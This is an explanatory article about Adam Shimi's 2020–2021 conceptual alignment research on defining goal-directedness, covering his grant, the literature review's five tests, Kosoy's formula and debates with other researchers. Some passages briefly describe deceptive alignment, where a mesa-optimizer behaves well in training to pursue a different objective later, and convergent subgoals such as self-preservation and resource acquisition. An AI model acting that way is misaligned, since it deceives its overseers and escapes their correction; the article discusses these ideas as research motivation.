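# Adam Shimi's independent AI alignment research, 2020–2021

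## How Shimi entered alignment research and why the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it

Adam Shimi is a computer scientist who worked on AI alignment as an independent researcher in 2020 and 2021 and later joined the company Conjecture. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of Shimi's writing from those two years is about goal-directedness, the property of pursuing a goal. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that it will be goal-directed, but researchers disagree about what that means.

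The work is conceptual alignment research. It clarifies problems, concepts and arguments, and involves no experiments on models. Shimi published it mainly on the Alignment Forum, a public website where researchers post alignment work and comment on it. In a comment (listed under *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*), Shimi noted that the Forum has a certain style of research, and that someone who reads nothing else will miss, for instance, the work of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group.

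### From distributed computing to alignment

Shimi wrote a PhD thesis, *On the Power of Rounds* (2020), at IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse. Its field, distributed computing, studies what separate processes can compute together when none of them has access to the full state of the others. Messages may arrive late or never, machines may crash, and clocks may drift. Each set of assumptions about these faults defines a different model, and Shimi counted at least 15 models in the 2020 proceedings of a single conference. Models of sequential computing can all be compared with the Turing machine, since each is either equivalent to it or weaker, but distributed computing has no such common standard, and some of its models cannot be ranked against each other.

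The thesis concerns one attempt at a common language, the Heard-Of model, which divides a computation into rounds. Each round has a directed graph, in which an arrow from process p to process q means that q received p's message for that round before moving on to the next. A run of the system is then a sequence of graphs, and a communication model is the set of sequences it permits, called a heard-of predicate. *Derivation of Heard-Of Predicates From Elementary Behavioral Patterns* (Shimi, Hurault and Queinnec, 2020), written with the thesis supervisors, builds complicated predicates from simple ones through operations such as union, succession and repetition. Bounds for the complicated models could then be derived from how the simple ones were combined.

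In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), Shimi called his thesis probably the weirdest ever defended at the laboratory. Theorists of distributed computing normally publish new algorithms, impossibility proofs, lower bounds or models, but only one of his papers contained any of these. Instead, he had taken an existing formalism, supplied the missing formal link between it and the models most researchers used, and worked out what the abstraction loses. Reviewers, colleagues and advisors did not know what to do with the result, and by his own account he didn't either.

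Shimi later called this deconfusion, which means making a concept clear enough to reason about coherently, whether or not anyone fully formalises it. The term comes from Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. In MIRI's 2018 research update, quoted on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, Soares described the aim as being able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Shimi read Soares's post several times without noticing the connection with his thesis, and saw it only in hindsight.

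Shimi moved into alignment research while finishing his PhD. From mid-2020 he worked with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI. On 9 November 2020, five weeks before defending his thesis, he posted the first essay in a sequence on goal-directedness.

### Why goal-directedness

AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This definition is rough because it doesn't specify how consistently the system must do this or what may count as a favoured outcome. A weak chess player wants to win but mostly loses, so having a goal must be different from being good at reaching it.

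It is also unclear whether to define goal-directedness behaviourally, by what a system does across circumstances, or structurally, by what happens inside it, such as a search over plans. The two definitions can classify the same system differently, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives an example from the theory of computation. A deterministic machine has exactly one next step in every situation, while a non-deterministic machine may have several. If an engineer builds a deterministic machine that emulates a non-deterministic one, the result is non-deterministic judged by its behaviour and deterministic judged by its mechanism.

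Shimi's opening essay, *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), argues that goal-directedness is worth studying. Shimi, who was working on the subject with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, claimed that every approach to alignment he knew of would benefit from a clearer concept, and he went through eleven lines of research to support this. He grouped the reasons under overseeing AI systems during training, adding structure to utility functions, and clarifying agency and optimisation.

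The most worrying case for oversight involves a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself runs an optimisation process, possibly for an objective other than the one its developers trained it on. In deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer with a different objective behaves as its training rewards so that it can pursue that objective later. The main proposals against this feed an overseer's judgement of the danger back into training, which requires the overseer to recognise deception in a model that is behaving well. Checking for myopia, the property of making only short-term plans, may be easier. A deceptive model presumably has to plan far ahead, so a guarantee of myopia would rule deception out. Myopia has no agreed definition, but several researchers treat long-term goals as an important part of goal-directedness. Shimi therefore argued that understanding goal-directedness would help to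 define myopia, which would help to detect deception. The argument is reasonable, but it has several steps, and the research would help in this way only if all of them hold.

The argument about utility functions is more solid because it starts from a provable defect. A utility function represents preferences by assigning a number to each state or history of the world, and alignment researchers often use one to represent a system's goal. But every system maximises some utility function. If π is the rule that gives a deterministic system's action after each possible history, we can define u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π prescribes, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. The system then maximises u perfectly, whatever it does. For example, a stone maximises the function that rewards lying still. So knowing that a system maximises a utility function doesn't tell us whether it has a goal in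 any ordinary sense.

Shimi gave the DeepMind safety team's work on agent incentives as an example of where this matters. The team draws a causal graph of an agent's situation, marks one node as the agent's utility, and uses the graph to derive which other nodes the agent would gain from observing and which from controlling. Shimi suggested that adding some structure to separate real goals from arbitrary utility functions would bring the derived incentives closer to those of systems people might actually build.

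The remaining group concerns the mathematical theory of agents. Shimi's example is embedded agency, the set of problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it has to model. He wrote that a perfect model of the world would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end, so the model cannot be exact. Describing some parts of the world as systems with goals would then be a useful way to compress it. In the comments on the essay, Vladimir Nesov replied that self-reference alone does not prevent an exact model, because some programs, known as quines, print their own complete source code. Shimi conceded that he had run several different problems together and offered a new wording, which Nesov also rejected.

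The conclusion does not depend on the faulty premise. John Wentworth, another independent alignment researcher, pointed out in the same thread that an agent can hold a model that refers to itself, but the agent is too small to expand that model fully and can answer only some questions from it. An agent with limited memory and time has reason to compress its model even if an exact one is possible in theory.

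In the November 2020 essay, Shimi listed who could use a clear concept of goal-directedness, then planned to build one from philosophical intuitions. He did not explain how these uses should shape the definition or derive any tests from them. In a later post, *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, he called his refusal to start from applications a mistake that had slowed him down, and thanked Wentworth for pushing the point. That post focuses on four applications and derives requirements from each. One is the study of convergent subgoals, which are aims such as self-preservation and acquiring resources that serve almost any further goal. If goal-directedness is to explain why AI systems might develop such aims, a system that has them should not count as barely goal-directed, and a definition that classes it that way is a bad one.

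### The grant

The Long-Term Future Fund uses donations to fund people and projects that its managers expect to improve humanity's long-run prospects, and much of the money goes to work on AI. The fund was small at the time. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 and had three regular managers, who supervised temporary "guest managers". Its *May 2021* (2021) payout report lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795, an average of about $61,000. Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, to help him move from theoretical computer science into AI. The payout date was 2 April 2021.

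Adam Gleave, one of the fund's regular managers, wrote the evaluation. He relied mainly on a literature review on goal-directedness that Shimi had already written with Campolo and Collman, which sorts the intuitions behind the concept. The review helped Shimi get the grant. Gleave thought it was an excellent introduction and a good example of research distillation, which means explaining and organising existing research so that others can use it. He thought universities and the large AI companies give people too little reason to do such work. Because alignment was still a fairly small field, he was unsure that it needed much distillation yet, but he expected that a little more would help and that the need would grow with the field.

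Shimi also planned to formalise goal-directedness. Gleave found this promising because loose language was common in AI safety and often led researchers to misunderstand each other. He doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a formal definition that everybody accepted, but he expected attempts to reveal hidden assumptions and eventually lead to a more precise classification of kinds of goal-directedness. The later work should be judged by this modest standard, since the fund did not pay for a final definition.

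Gleave set a fairly high bar for funding long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi met it for three reasons. His PhD had given him enough research experience to make progress with little supervision. Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, which provided some accountability and an outside view. And Shimi eventually wanted a job at an organisation but had found the search especially hard during the pandemic, so the grant could support him while he looked.

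Hubinger was Shimi's mentor and collaborator, and also one of the fund's guest managers in that round. He took no part in the vote or the final discussion, but others still counted his mentoring in Shimi's favour.

Gleave's main worry was Shimi's track record. Shimi's papers on distributed computing had six citations between them, and he had not worked in AI safety long enough to show whether he was better suited to it. But the papers had appeared at reasonable conferences, one of them at PODC, which Gleave understood to be among the best in the field. Gleave did not know the area well enough to judge the papers himself, so he relied mostly on his impression of Shimi's recent alignment posts.

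Shimi's own account of the thesis, published two months after the payout, makes both signals harder to interpret. He wrote that his only paper to get into the field's most prestigious conference, presumably the one at PODC, was also the only one with a conventional kind of result. The rest, he said, was conceptual clarification that colleagues found interesting but had no use for. This may explain the six citations without implying that he lacked ability, but it is not entirely reassuring, because he proposed to do the same kind of work in alignment. The better argument for the grant is that people in alignment had more use for conceptual clarification. They were already complaining that they did not know what their central terms meant, whereas distributed computing had plenty of working formalisms and little demand for examining them.

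The fund paid Shimi a further $17,355 that year, which brought the total to $77,355. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, list the payment as "slack money". Shimi had found the first grant tight and thought that extra money would make him more productive. This time Hubinger was the evaluator. He wrote that the fund was still excited by the research and called the top-up "a very robustly good grant", but he didn't discuss any particular piece of work. The brevity is no sign of doubt, because the fund was making more grants by then and had shortened its write-ups for lack of managers' time. But Hubinger was Shimi's mentor and wrote only a few lines, so his evaluation is much weaker evidence of the quality of Shimi's first months on the grant than Gleave's report is.

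## Five tests for saying that a system pursues a goal

The literature review that helped Shimi get the grant discusses an argument by Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Many people in alignment expected a superintelligent system to look like a maximiser of expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. They expected this because any other system can be exploited. For example, a traveller who pays to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley ends up in the same place with less money. A superintelligent system would presumably notice and stop making such a mistake. It then seemed to follow that the system would pursue a goal, and probably a dangerous one.

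Shah rejected that last step because every system, even a stone, maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the exact history of observations and actions that the system produces, and 0 to every other history. Shah's example was a robot that only twitches, which AI Impacts restates as a creature whose only wish is to make the right twitch at each point in its history. The traveller can also be maximising a utility function, because a function over histories can favour round trips.

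Shah still thought that people would probably build goal-directed AI, but he based this on what people want from machines, which no theorem about utility can establish. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, replied that the theorems were only meant to describe how a system that already has a goal should choose, which is compatible with Shah's view. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found several disputes about what Shah's argument implied, but they found nobody who defended defining goals as the set of all utility functions.

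### What the literature asks of a definition

Shimi and his two co-authors collected what writers in alignment, philosophy and psychology seem to mean by goal-directedness, and turned each common intuition into a test for definitions. They followed Kosoy's suggestion that intuitions are to philosophy what experimental data are to science, so a definition should agree with them in simple cases and contradict one only for good reason. They assumed only that goal-directedness comes in levels, some of which may not be comparable.

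Shimi and his co-authors did not endorse all five tests. When Shah's newsletter presented them as properties that a goal-directed system should have, Shimi objected that the review had only extracted them from the literature, and Shah changed the wording. Some readers would have preferred the review to start from the arguments about AI risk rather than from the existing literature.

Shah's argument leads to the test that the possible goals must be a smaller set than all utility functions, or must not be utility functions at all. One option is to admit only simple functions. Shah expected a system with a utility function written into its program to behave as if it had a goal, because such a function has to be fairly short. Another option is to require that the system's available actions make a real difference to its expected utility, which excludes systems that get the maximum whatever they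 do. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replaced utility functions with goals described in terms of the system's own concepts, which may refer to outcomes, to rules or to its own thinking. This is closer to how people have goals, but nobody knew how to find such concepts inside a trained model.

The test of explainability comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting a system. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance assumes that the parts have functions, as an engineer does when treating a circuit as a set of logic gates. The intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and assumes it acts rationally on them. We can take the intentional stance towards anything, but Dennett thought we should do so only where it improves our predictions or makes them easier to make. The physicist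 Max Tegmark similarly calls behaviour goal-oriented if its effects explain it more easily than its causes do. For example, a footballer's wish to score explains the kick more easily than Newton's laws do, although those laws are the easier explanation of the ball's flight. The review's test is therefore that a definition should provide explanations in terms of goals, and that their predictive advantage over mechanical explanations should grow with goal-directedness.

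For example, suppose a robot on a grid of 100 cells can move up, down, left or right. A table listing its move in each cell takes 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits. If the robot always takes a shortest path to one target cell, we can replace the table with the name of the target. That takes about 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128, plus a fixed number of bits for a planner, a program that works out shortest paths. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the table grows to 20,000 bits, while the name of the target grows to about 14 bits and the planner stays the same size.

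A table filled in at random rarely has such a shortcut. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that short. But a short description is not enough to show that a system has a goal. Campolo had proposed in a separate post that goal-directed behaviour has a short description, and Shah pointed out that always taking the same action has a very short one and no apparent goal. The test handles this case because it compares two explanations. "Always move up" takes 2 bits, and no explanation with a target and a planner can be shorter.

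### The experiment with agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this kind of comparison in an experiment. Their observer watches a triangle move through a small maze that contains four coloured balloons, and gives equal prior probability to two kinds of explanation. A "device" merely reacts: its next move depends on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. An "agent" has one of the balloons as its goal and makes a best move towards it, except for random errors at some rate ε. To find which balloon fits, the method uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour what reward a system is pursuing. Bayes' rule then gives

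P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the agents, and M_d is the same average over all the devices. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
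| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Taking a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, but only just |

Shimi and his co-authors took these results as partial support for Dennett, since they match what most people would say about each trajectory. But the probability that a system is an agent doesn't measure how goal-directed it is. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct walk to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon is hard to reach by accident, so even an inefficient walk there is strong evidence of a goal.

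Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which explanations the observer considers. The system that changed its target counts as one only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals in that case. With fixed goals, the figure for agents rises to 92.14, and the system counts as a device instead. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) extends the point to measures of goal-directedness in general, arguing that they indicate only how well a formal model fits a system.

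Shimi later reviewed the experiment on its own and called it a valuable first step, but he was not satisfied with it as a formal version of the intentional stance. The experimenters picked the four goals by hand, and an observer who has to search through every possible reward function will find contrived ones like Shah's. The paper proposes a penalty on agents for this, which Shimi found ad hoc. His best objection is that the experiment can explain mistakes only as random error, whereas Dennett's account explains them through incomplete or false beliefs. For example, an average chess player is plainly trying to beat a grandmaster but will lose because of what the player fails to see.

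Another of Shimi's objections is weaker. He worried that a constant reward would predict any behaviour as well as possible, because it makes every action optimal. But the paper's agents choose evenly among equally good actions, so under a constant reward each of the four moves has a probability of at most one quarter, which is no better than guessing.

The experiment provides little evidence about complicated systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the experiment covered only small gridworlds. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later adapted a different method of inverse reinforcement learning to measure goal-directedness.

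### Generalisation, time and competence

Goal-directed systems should also generalise, meaning they adapt their behaviour when the environment changes. Psychologists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit for more than fifty years. Habits are automatic and take little effort but are inflexible, while goal-directed behaviour takes deliberation and can adjust. Shah gave an example with noughts and crosses, in which one program searches possible continuations for a winning strategy and another looks up each move in a table. They can play identically until someone changes the rule for winning. Then the program that searches can still win, but the table is useless.

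The literature review found nobody who denied the link between goals and generalisation, at least for reasonably competent systems. Generalising well is not always good, because a mesa-optimizer may adapt very well to new circumstances while pursuing an objective its developers never intended.

According to the far-sightedness test, the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be. Only the alignment literature supports this test. Ngo requires sensitivity to effects over long times and large distances, and Shah's examples of AI without goals include systems that serve only their supervisor's short-term preferences. Dennett and the psychologists have no such requirement, and someone who wants a glass of water now has a goal. The review suggests that the intuition comes from safety concerns, since deceptive alignment and the pursuit of convergent subgoals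 both require a system to consider later consequences. Far-sightedness therefore seems more like a condition for danger than a part of having a goal.

On competence, the authors distinguished ideal accomplishment from efficiency, which people often conflate. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can get towards its goal across different contexts, such as whether it can beat a range of chess opponents. Efficiency is how fast it gets there, such as how many moves it takes to win. Their test requires only a minimum of ideal accomplishment, because observers can't tell what goal a system has if it fails at everything. Beyond that minimum, more skill makes no difference. Structural definitions don't need even the minimum, since an engineer could find the goal by looking inside the system.

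Efficiency, by contrast, should increase with goal-directedness. The intentional stance assumes rational action, so a system that fits it well moves towards its goal as efficiently as its beliefs allow. The review also gives a counterexample, the quantilizer, which was designed by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It chooses at random among the top few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one, in order to reach the goal without the side effects of extreme optimisation. It deliberately gives up efficiency and still seems to have the goal, so this half of the test is less secure than the other.

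### Why optimisation and agency are different concepts

"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" also considers whether an existing concept, such as optimisation, could replace goal-directedness. Optimisation has at least two meanings. One is internal search, in which a system goes through possibilities and picks the best by some criterion. Structural definitions of goal-directedness usually assume such a search, but Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, which does no searching. Requiring internal search would therefore mean rejecting about half of the literature.

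Alex Flint defines an optimising system by its results, as one that reliably pushes the world into a small set of target states. A growing tree and a program that computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate both fit this definition, but neither passes all five tests. Conversely, an incompetent system may have a goal without ever pushing the world towards it.

Agency overlaps more with goal-directedness, and Ngo uses the words interchangeably. But Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who drew a definition of agency from several sciences, also require that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings and act by its own norms. Their definition excludes systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside, which would rule out much of what AI researchers call an agent. The three authors thought goal-directedness was the more tractable concept.

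### Four proposals against the tests

The review then applies the tests to four existing proposals. The table gives the results in brief.

| Test | Intentional stance | Utility version of the stance | Ngo's criteria | Kosoy's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Fails: no account of what a goal is | Passes if only simple functions count | Promising but hard to assess | Utility function plus prior, with a charge for complexity |
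| Explainability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Clear only for perfect policies |
| Generalisation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Far-sightedness | Silent | Silent | Passes | Silent |
| Competence | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The intentional stance does well on the tests, partly because Dennett's book is a large part of the literature behind them. Its main defect is vagueness. Dennett did not specify how to trade accuracy against computing time, or how many errors an explanation may make. This vagueness matters because people readily ascribe minds to things. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned their sentences into questions. In a later experiment with a humanoid robot, however, participants slightly preferred explanations in terms of design.

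To address this, a Forum user named Ronny proposed the utility version in reply to Shah. Under this version, a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe it is as a maximiser of expected utility. Shah's twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the world, considers every alternative and finds that twitching scores highest. But the test needs some measure of simplicity, and the review left open which one to use.

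Ngo's proposal is structural and lists six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices take account of effects over long times and large distances;
- coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best;
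- flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Shimi and his co-authors' only serious criticism was that the list deals more with how goal-directedness arises than with what follows from it, which makes it less useful for predicting behaviour. They found no other source that required self-awareness, and left it out of their tests.

Kosoy's definition grew out of a correspondence with Shimi and is the only one of the four in fully mathematical form. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. For a number g > 0, π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

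if EU(π′) ≥ EU(π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

The prior ζ is a probabilistic model of the environment, and EU(π) is the expected value of U when π acts in that environment. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The Solomonoff prior ζ₀ covers all computable environments and favours those with short programs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ₀ departs from ζ, and is used here as the complexity of ζ. A policy has goal-directed intelligence g if any policy that does as well at the goal needs a description at least g bits longer than the goal's.

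This blocks Shah's trick, because a utility function that rewards exactly what π does must contain a description of π. K(U) is then about as large as K(π), which leaves g near zero. A contrived prior, on which every departure from π leads to disaster, adds complexity in the same way.

Kosoy also proved that, of two policies with the same goal, the one with more goal-directed intelligence gets better results, which is the link with efficiency that the test requires. Suppose π₁ and π₂ have the same goal, meaning the same U and ζ, and their greatest values of g for that goal are g₁ and g₂, with g₁ > g₂. Write C for D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U). Since π₂ fails the condition at g₁, some policy π does at least as well as π₂ and has K(π) < C + g₁. But any policy that does at least as well as π₁ has a complexity of at least C + g₁, so π does worse than π₁. Hence EU(π₂) ≤ EU(π) < EU(π₁).

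The formula is weakest on explainability because it sets a minimum on the complexity of a successful policy but no maximum, so a policy with high g could still be very hard to describe. Oddly, g for the robot on the grid can never exceed the length of the planner, however big the grid is. The robot's whole behaviour follows from the target and the planner, so its description is longer than its goal's by at most the planner's length. Another version of Kosoy's formula also counts computing time and memory. It suits such cases better because finding a good action can take far more computation than checking whether an outcome is good.

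The authors judged the utility version of the intentional stance and Kosoy's formula the most promising of the four, though both needed more work. The utility version still lacked a measure of simplicity, and Kosoy listed the difficulty of computing g for a given policy as an open problem.

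## Disputes over how to define goal-directedness

Most of the review's tests concern a system's behaviour, while Ngo's proposal concerns its internal workings. Shimi had already argued in 2020 that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. On this view, two systems that would act identically in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, even if their source code differs.

### Behaviour or structure

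Shimi's argument began with two questions raised by Shah: whether a competitive AI has to be goal-directed, and whether a less goal-directed AI would be safer. Answering them requires predicting a system's competitiveness and safety from its goal-directedness. Competitiveness and safety depend only on what the system does, so two systems that behave identically are equally competitive and equally safe. If one were more goal-directed than the other, that difference would predict nothing about either property. Shimi concluded that a useful concept of goal-directedness should not allow such a difference.

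The argument also assumes, as Shimi stated, that different levels of goal-directedness always come with different levels of safety or competitiveness. Wentworth rejected this assumption. He agreed that a misaligned AI with a goal is dangerous, but thought that an AI could also be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop. So two systems could be equally dangerous even if only one has a goal.

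Wentworth also thought that Shimi had the causal order wrong, since goals cause behaviour and behaviour causes harm. If so, we can't infer anything about what goals depend on from the fact that harm depends only on behaviour. Wentworth said he was quite open to a behavioural definition, but he thought Shimi's argument gave it no significant support.

Shimi accepted these criticisms. He still preferred a behavioural definition but admitted that he had no conclusive argument for it. He resisted only Wentworth's remaining objection, that goal-directedness matters mainly because humans have goals. Wentworth reasoned that alignment aims at AI that does what people want, so it needs a concept of goal-directedness that applies to people. Shimi first answered that his questions were about AI. Wentworth suggested that he find another name for the property if he didn't mean to cover the usual cases,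 and Shimi then conceded that he had replied too defensively, since many of his own examples involved people. But he still expected to learn more by starting with simpler systems.

Another commenter defended the use of internal structure in the definition with the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The full program searches through possible continuations before it moves, but its value network, which evaluates positions, still plays very well without the search. It would be hard to tell from their games that the two work differently, but knowing that they do helps predict what each will do in a position nobody has seen it play.

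Shimi replied that by behaviour he meant everything the system would ever do in any situation. Anyone who knew all that would have nothing left to predict. He gave the example of anger. If a person would act exactly the same whether angry or pretending, the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether that person will throw a punch. He granted that nobody could ever collect such a complete record, and that looking inside the system was the only practical way to get the information. The two sides therefore disagreed little in practice, since both would examine the system's internals.

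In a later post, Shimi wrote that he had produced "many confused and confusing ideas" about goal-directedness over the previous year. He now argued that we care about goal-directedness because of a range of behaviours, such as the pursuit of convergent subgoals, and that we don't yet know which behaviours belong in the range. Even a structural definition has to pick out structures that make systems behave in certain ways, so a better description of those behaviours would help everyone. He denied being a behaviourist because Dennett's intentional stance, which he favoured, uses a system's behaviour to ascribe beliefs and desires to it. He thought the crux was whether anyone could describe the range well enough, and he had seen no convincing argument that this was impossible. The revised claim is easier to defend than the 2020 one because it is about what to study rather than what goal-directedness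 is.

Mark Xu, who did research at MIRI with guidance from Hubinger, developed the structural side in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. On Xu's account, a system is goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. Xu cites the literature review and adapts four of its five tests to internal mechanisms. For example, the part of the system that encodes the goal should be compact. Xu drops the fifth test, far-sightedness, because far-sighted and short-sighted systems may differ only in a single number, the rate at which they discount the future.

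Xu also conjectured that the two definitions mostly agree. If the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough, a system that behaves as if it has a goal should also represent the goal explicitly and search for ways to reach it. The conjecture could fail because a program that solves mazes may use good rules of thumb instead of a systematic search, and nobody knows how much planning such rules can replace. Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures for systems that are competent and general enough. If they are true, the dispute matters less for advanced AI than for simple systems such as thermostats.

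Whether these claims are true depends on what training produces, and Ngo wanted to study that directly. He proposed identifying the kinds of thinking dangerous systems would share, such as long-term planning, and then finding which ways of building minds lead to them. Researchers could look for traits that add a lot of danger but little capability, and design training that prevents those traits from arising. This is a good reason to care about structure even if behaviour is ultimately all that matters, because preventing a behaviour requires knowing what causes it. Shimi replied that researchers did not yet understand the traits well enough to design such training.

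### Intuitions or arguments about risk

The other dispute was over whether to start from common intuitions about goals or from the arguments that AI is dangerous. Shimi planned to propose a definition, test it against the intuitions, and then test it against the arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, worried that the first test would rule out definitions that work perfectly well in the arguments. He thought that intuitions should guide the search but that a definition should not have to satisfy them. Shah made a similar complaint about a draft of the review. He found its discussion of explainability a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but he wanted a definition in order to understand AI risk, and he doubted that the resulting one would help much.

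Shimi called the alternative the "backward" approach. It meant taking an argument about AI risk, finding the property it relies on, and calling that property goal-directedness. He had tried this and given it up as circular, because it led him back to "trying to accomplish a goal," which is what a definition is supposed to explain. His example was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument for convergent subgoals. Omohundro expected AI systems to improve themselves, because a system with a goal will do things that clearly make it better at reaching the goal. When Shimi looked for the property behind this argument, he found only that the system tries to get better at accomplishing its goal. He got the same result for the next subgoal, rationality, and believed he would get it for every such argument.

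Shimi was right that Omohundro's argument contains no ready-made definition of goal-directedness. But we can still ask what separates systems that would develop the subgoals Omohundro describes from systems that would not. This approach isn't circular, and it provides cases that a definition should classify correctly.

Ngo objected that the two approaches were hardly distinct. If Shimi used only intuitions about human goals, he would probably miss important ideas, and if he also used intuitions about superintelligent systems, he would be doing much the same as the people who started from risk. Ngo also doubted that there was a fundamental property to find. Philosophers have no formal definition of a table or of democracy, and he expected agency to be a similar cluster of traits. He thought researchers should pick the useful traits and study how they interact.

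Shimi answered that his distinction had "felt shakier by the day" and that Ngo's point had led him to abandon it. He still thought there was a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, that researchers could adapt to particular uses. He also agreed with Kokotajlo that a definition could contradict some intuitions if it worked for the arguments about risk. Shah accepted Shimi's order of work and thought that Kokotajlo had only asked for a definition that made the arguments work, not said how to look for one. So by the end they disagreed mostly about emphasis.

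Shimi went further in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, writing that he had been wrong to reject the backward approach. Besides convergent subgoals, he considered the habit of modelling a system with a goal as an optimal policy, which always takes the best possible action. AlphaGo is very strong but not optimal, and the same is probably true of any AI that will be built for a difficult task. Studying a danger that arises only in optimal systems is probably a waste of time now, but if the danger also arises in competent systems, researchers who wait for optimality will notice it too late. A definition should therefore cover competent systems, but not so many that the category becomes useless.

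He also wanted the arguments about mesa-optimizers to apply to every goal-directed system, including those that run no explicit search. He wanted "approval-directed" systems, which do what an overseer would approve of, to count as less goal-directed than pure maximisers, although he could not yet explain convincingly why.

### Shimi's formal proposal

Shimi had told the Long-Term Future Fund that he planned to formalise goal-directedness, and he published a detailed behavioural attempt. In it, the system is a program π that acts in a finite collection of environments, and a goal g specifies the states to reach in each one. Shimi required that K(g) < K(π), where K is again Kolmogorov complexity. As in Kosoy's formula, this excludes goals that merely copy what the system does.

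Each remaining goal gets four scores between 0 and 1, which Shimi called its focus:

- complexity: 1 − 1/K(g);
- generalisation: how often π reaches the goal when it is reachable, minus a correction for goals that are easy to reach by accident;
- efficiency: the number of steps an optimal policy needs, divided by the number π takes, averaged over the cases where π succeeds;
- explainability: how well π's actions fit those of a policy trained to pursue g.

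The correction is 1/t, where t is the number of steps after which a system moving at random has reached the goal with some fixed probability. Suppose π reaches the goal from eight of the ten starting positions in a single environment. If t = 20, generalisation is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. If π always takes ten steps when six would be enough, efficiency is 0.6. A separate score measures how well the best simple mechanical model predicts π, so that an observer can compare that model with the explanation by goals.

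The system's goal-directedness is the full list of scores for all goals. Shimi suggested that if one goal generalises about twice as well as any other, we can call it the system's goal, and that otherwise the system has no clear goal. He thought systems with such a goal were more likely to have the safety problems Shah had in mind.

Shimi called these scores sufficient statistics. In statistics, the term means a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to some question. Wentworth objected that Shimi had not even tried to show that nothing else about a system could matter. He also found a specific fault in the explainability score, which is based on the average of

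(max q − q(a)) / max q,

where q gives the value of each action for the goal and a is the action π takes. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and π picks one worth 8. The error is 2/10 = 0.2. If we add 90 to both values, the preferences are unchanged, but the error falls to 2/100 = 0.02. The score therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Wentworth argued more generally that if several formulas seem equally plausible, we haven't understood the concept well enough to measure it. Any one of them is a proxy that will fail once someone optimises for it. Shimi agreed after a private conversation, and later gave the post as an example of his own tendency to formalise too early. The generalisation score has a similar problem. It subtracts the reciprocal of a number of steps from a proportion of starting positions, and the concept doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

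### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page, which Shimi helped to edit, still described the concept as "in need of formalization" when it was last updated, in December 2024. That month, MacDermott and colleagues presented maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a behavioural measure that also starts from Dennett's intentional stance but does not have the fault Wentworth had found.

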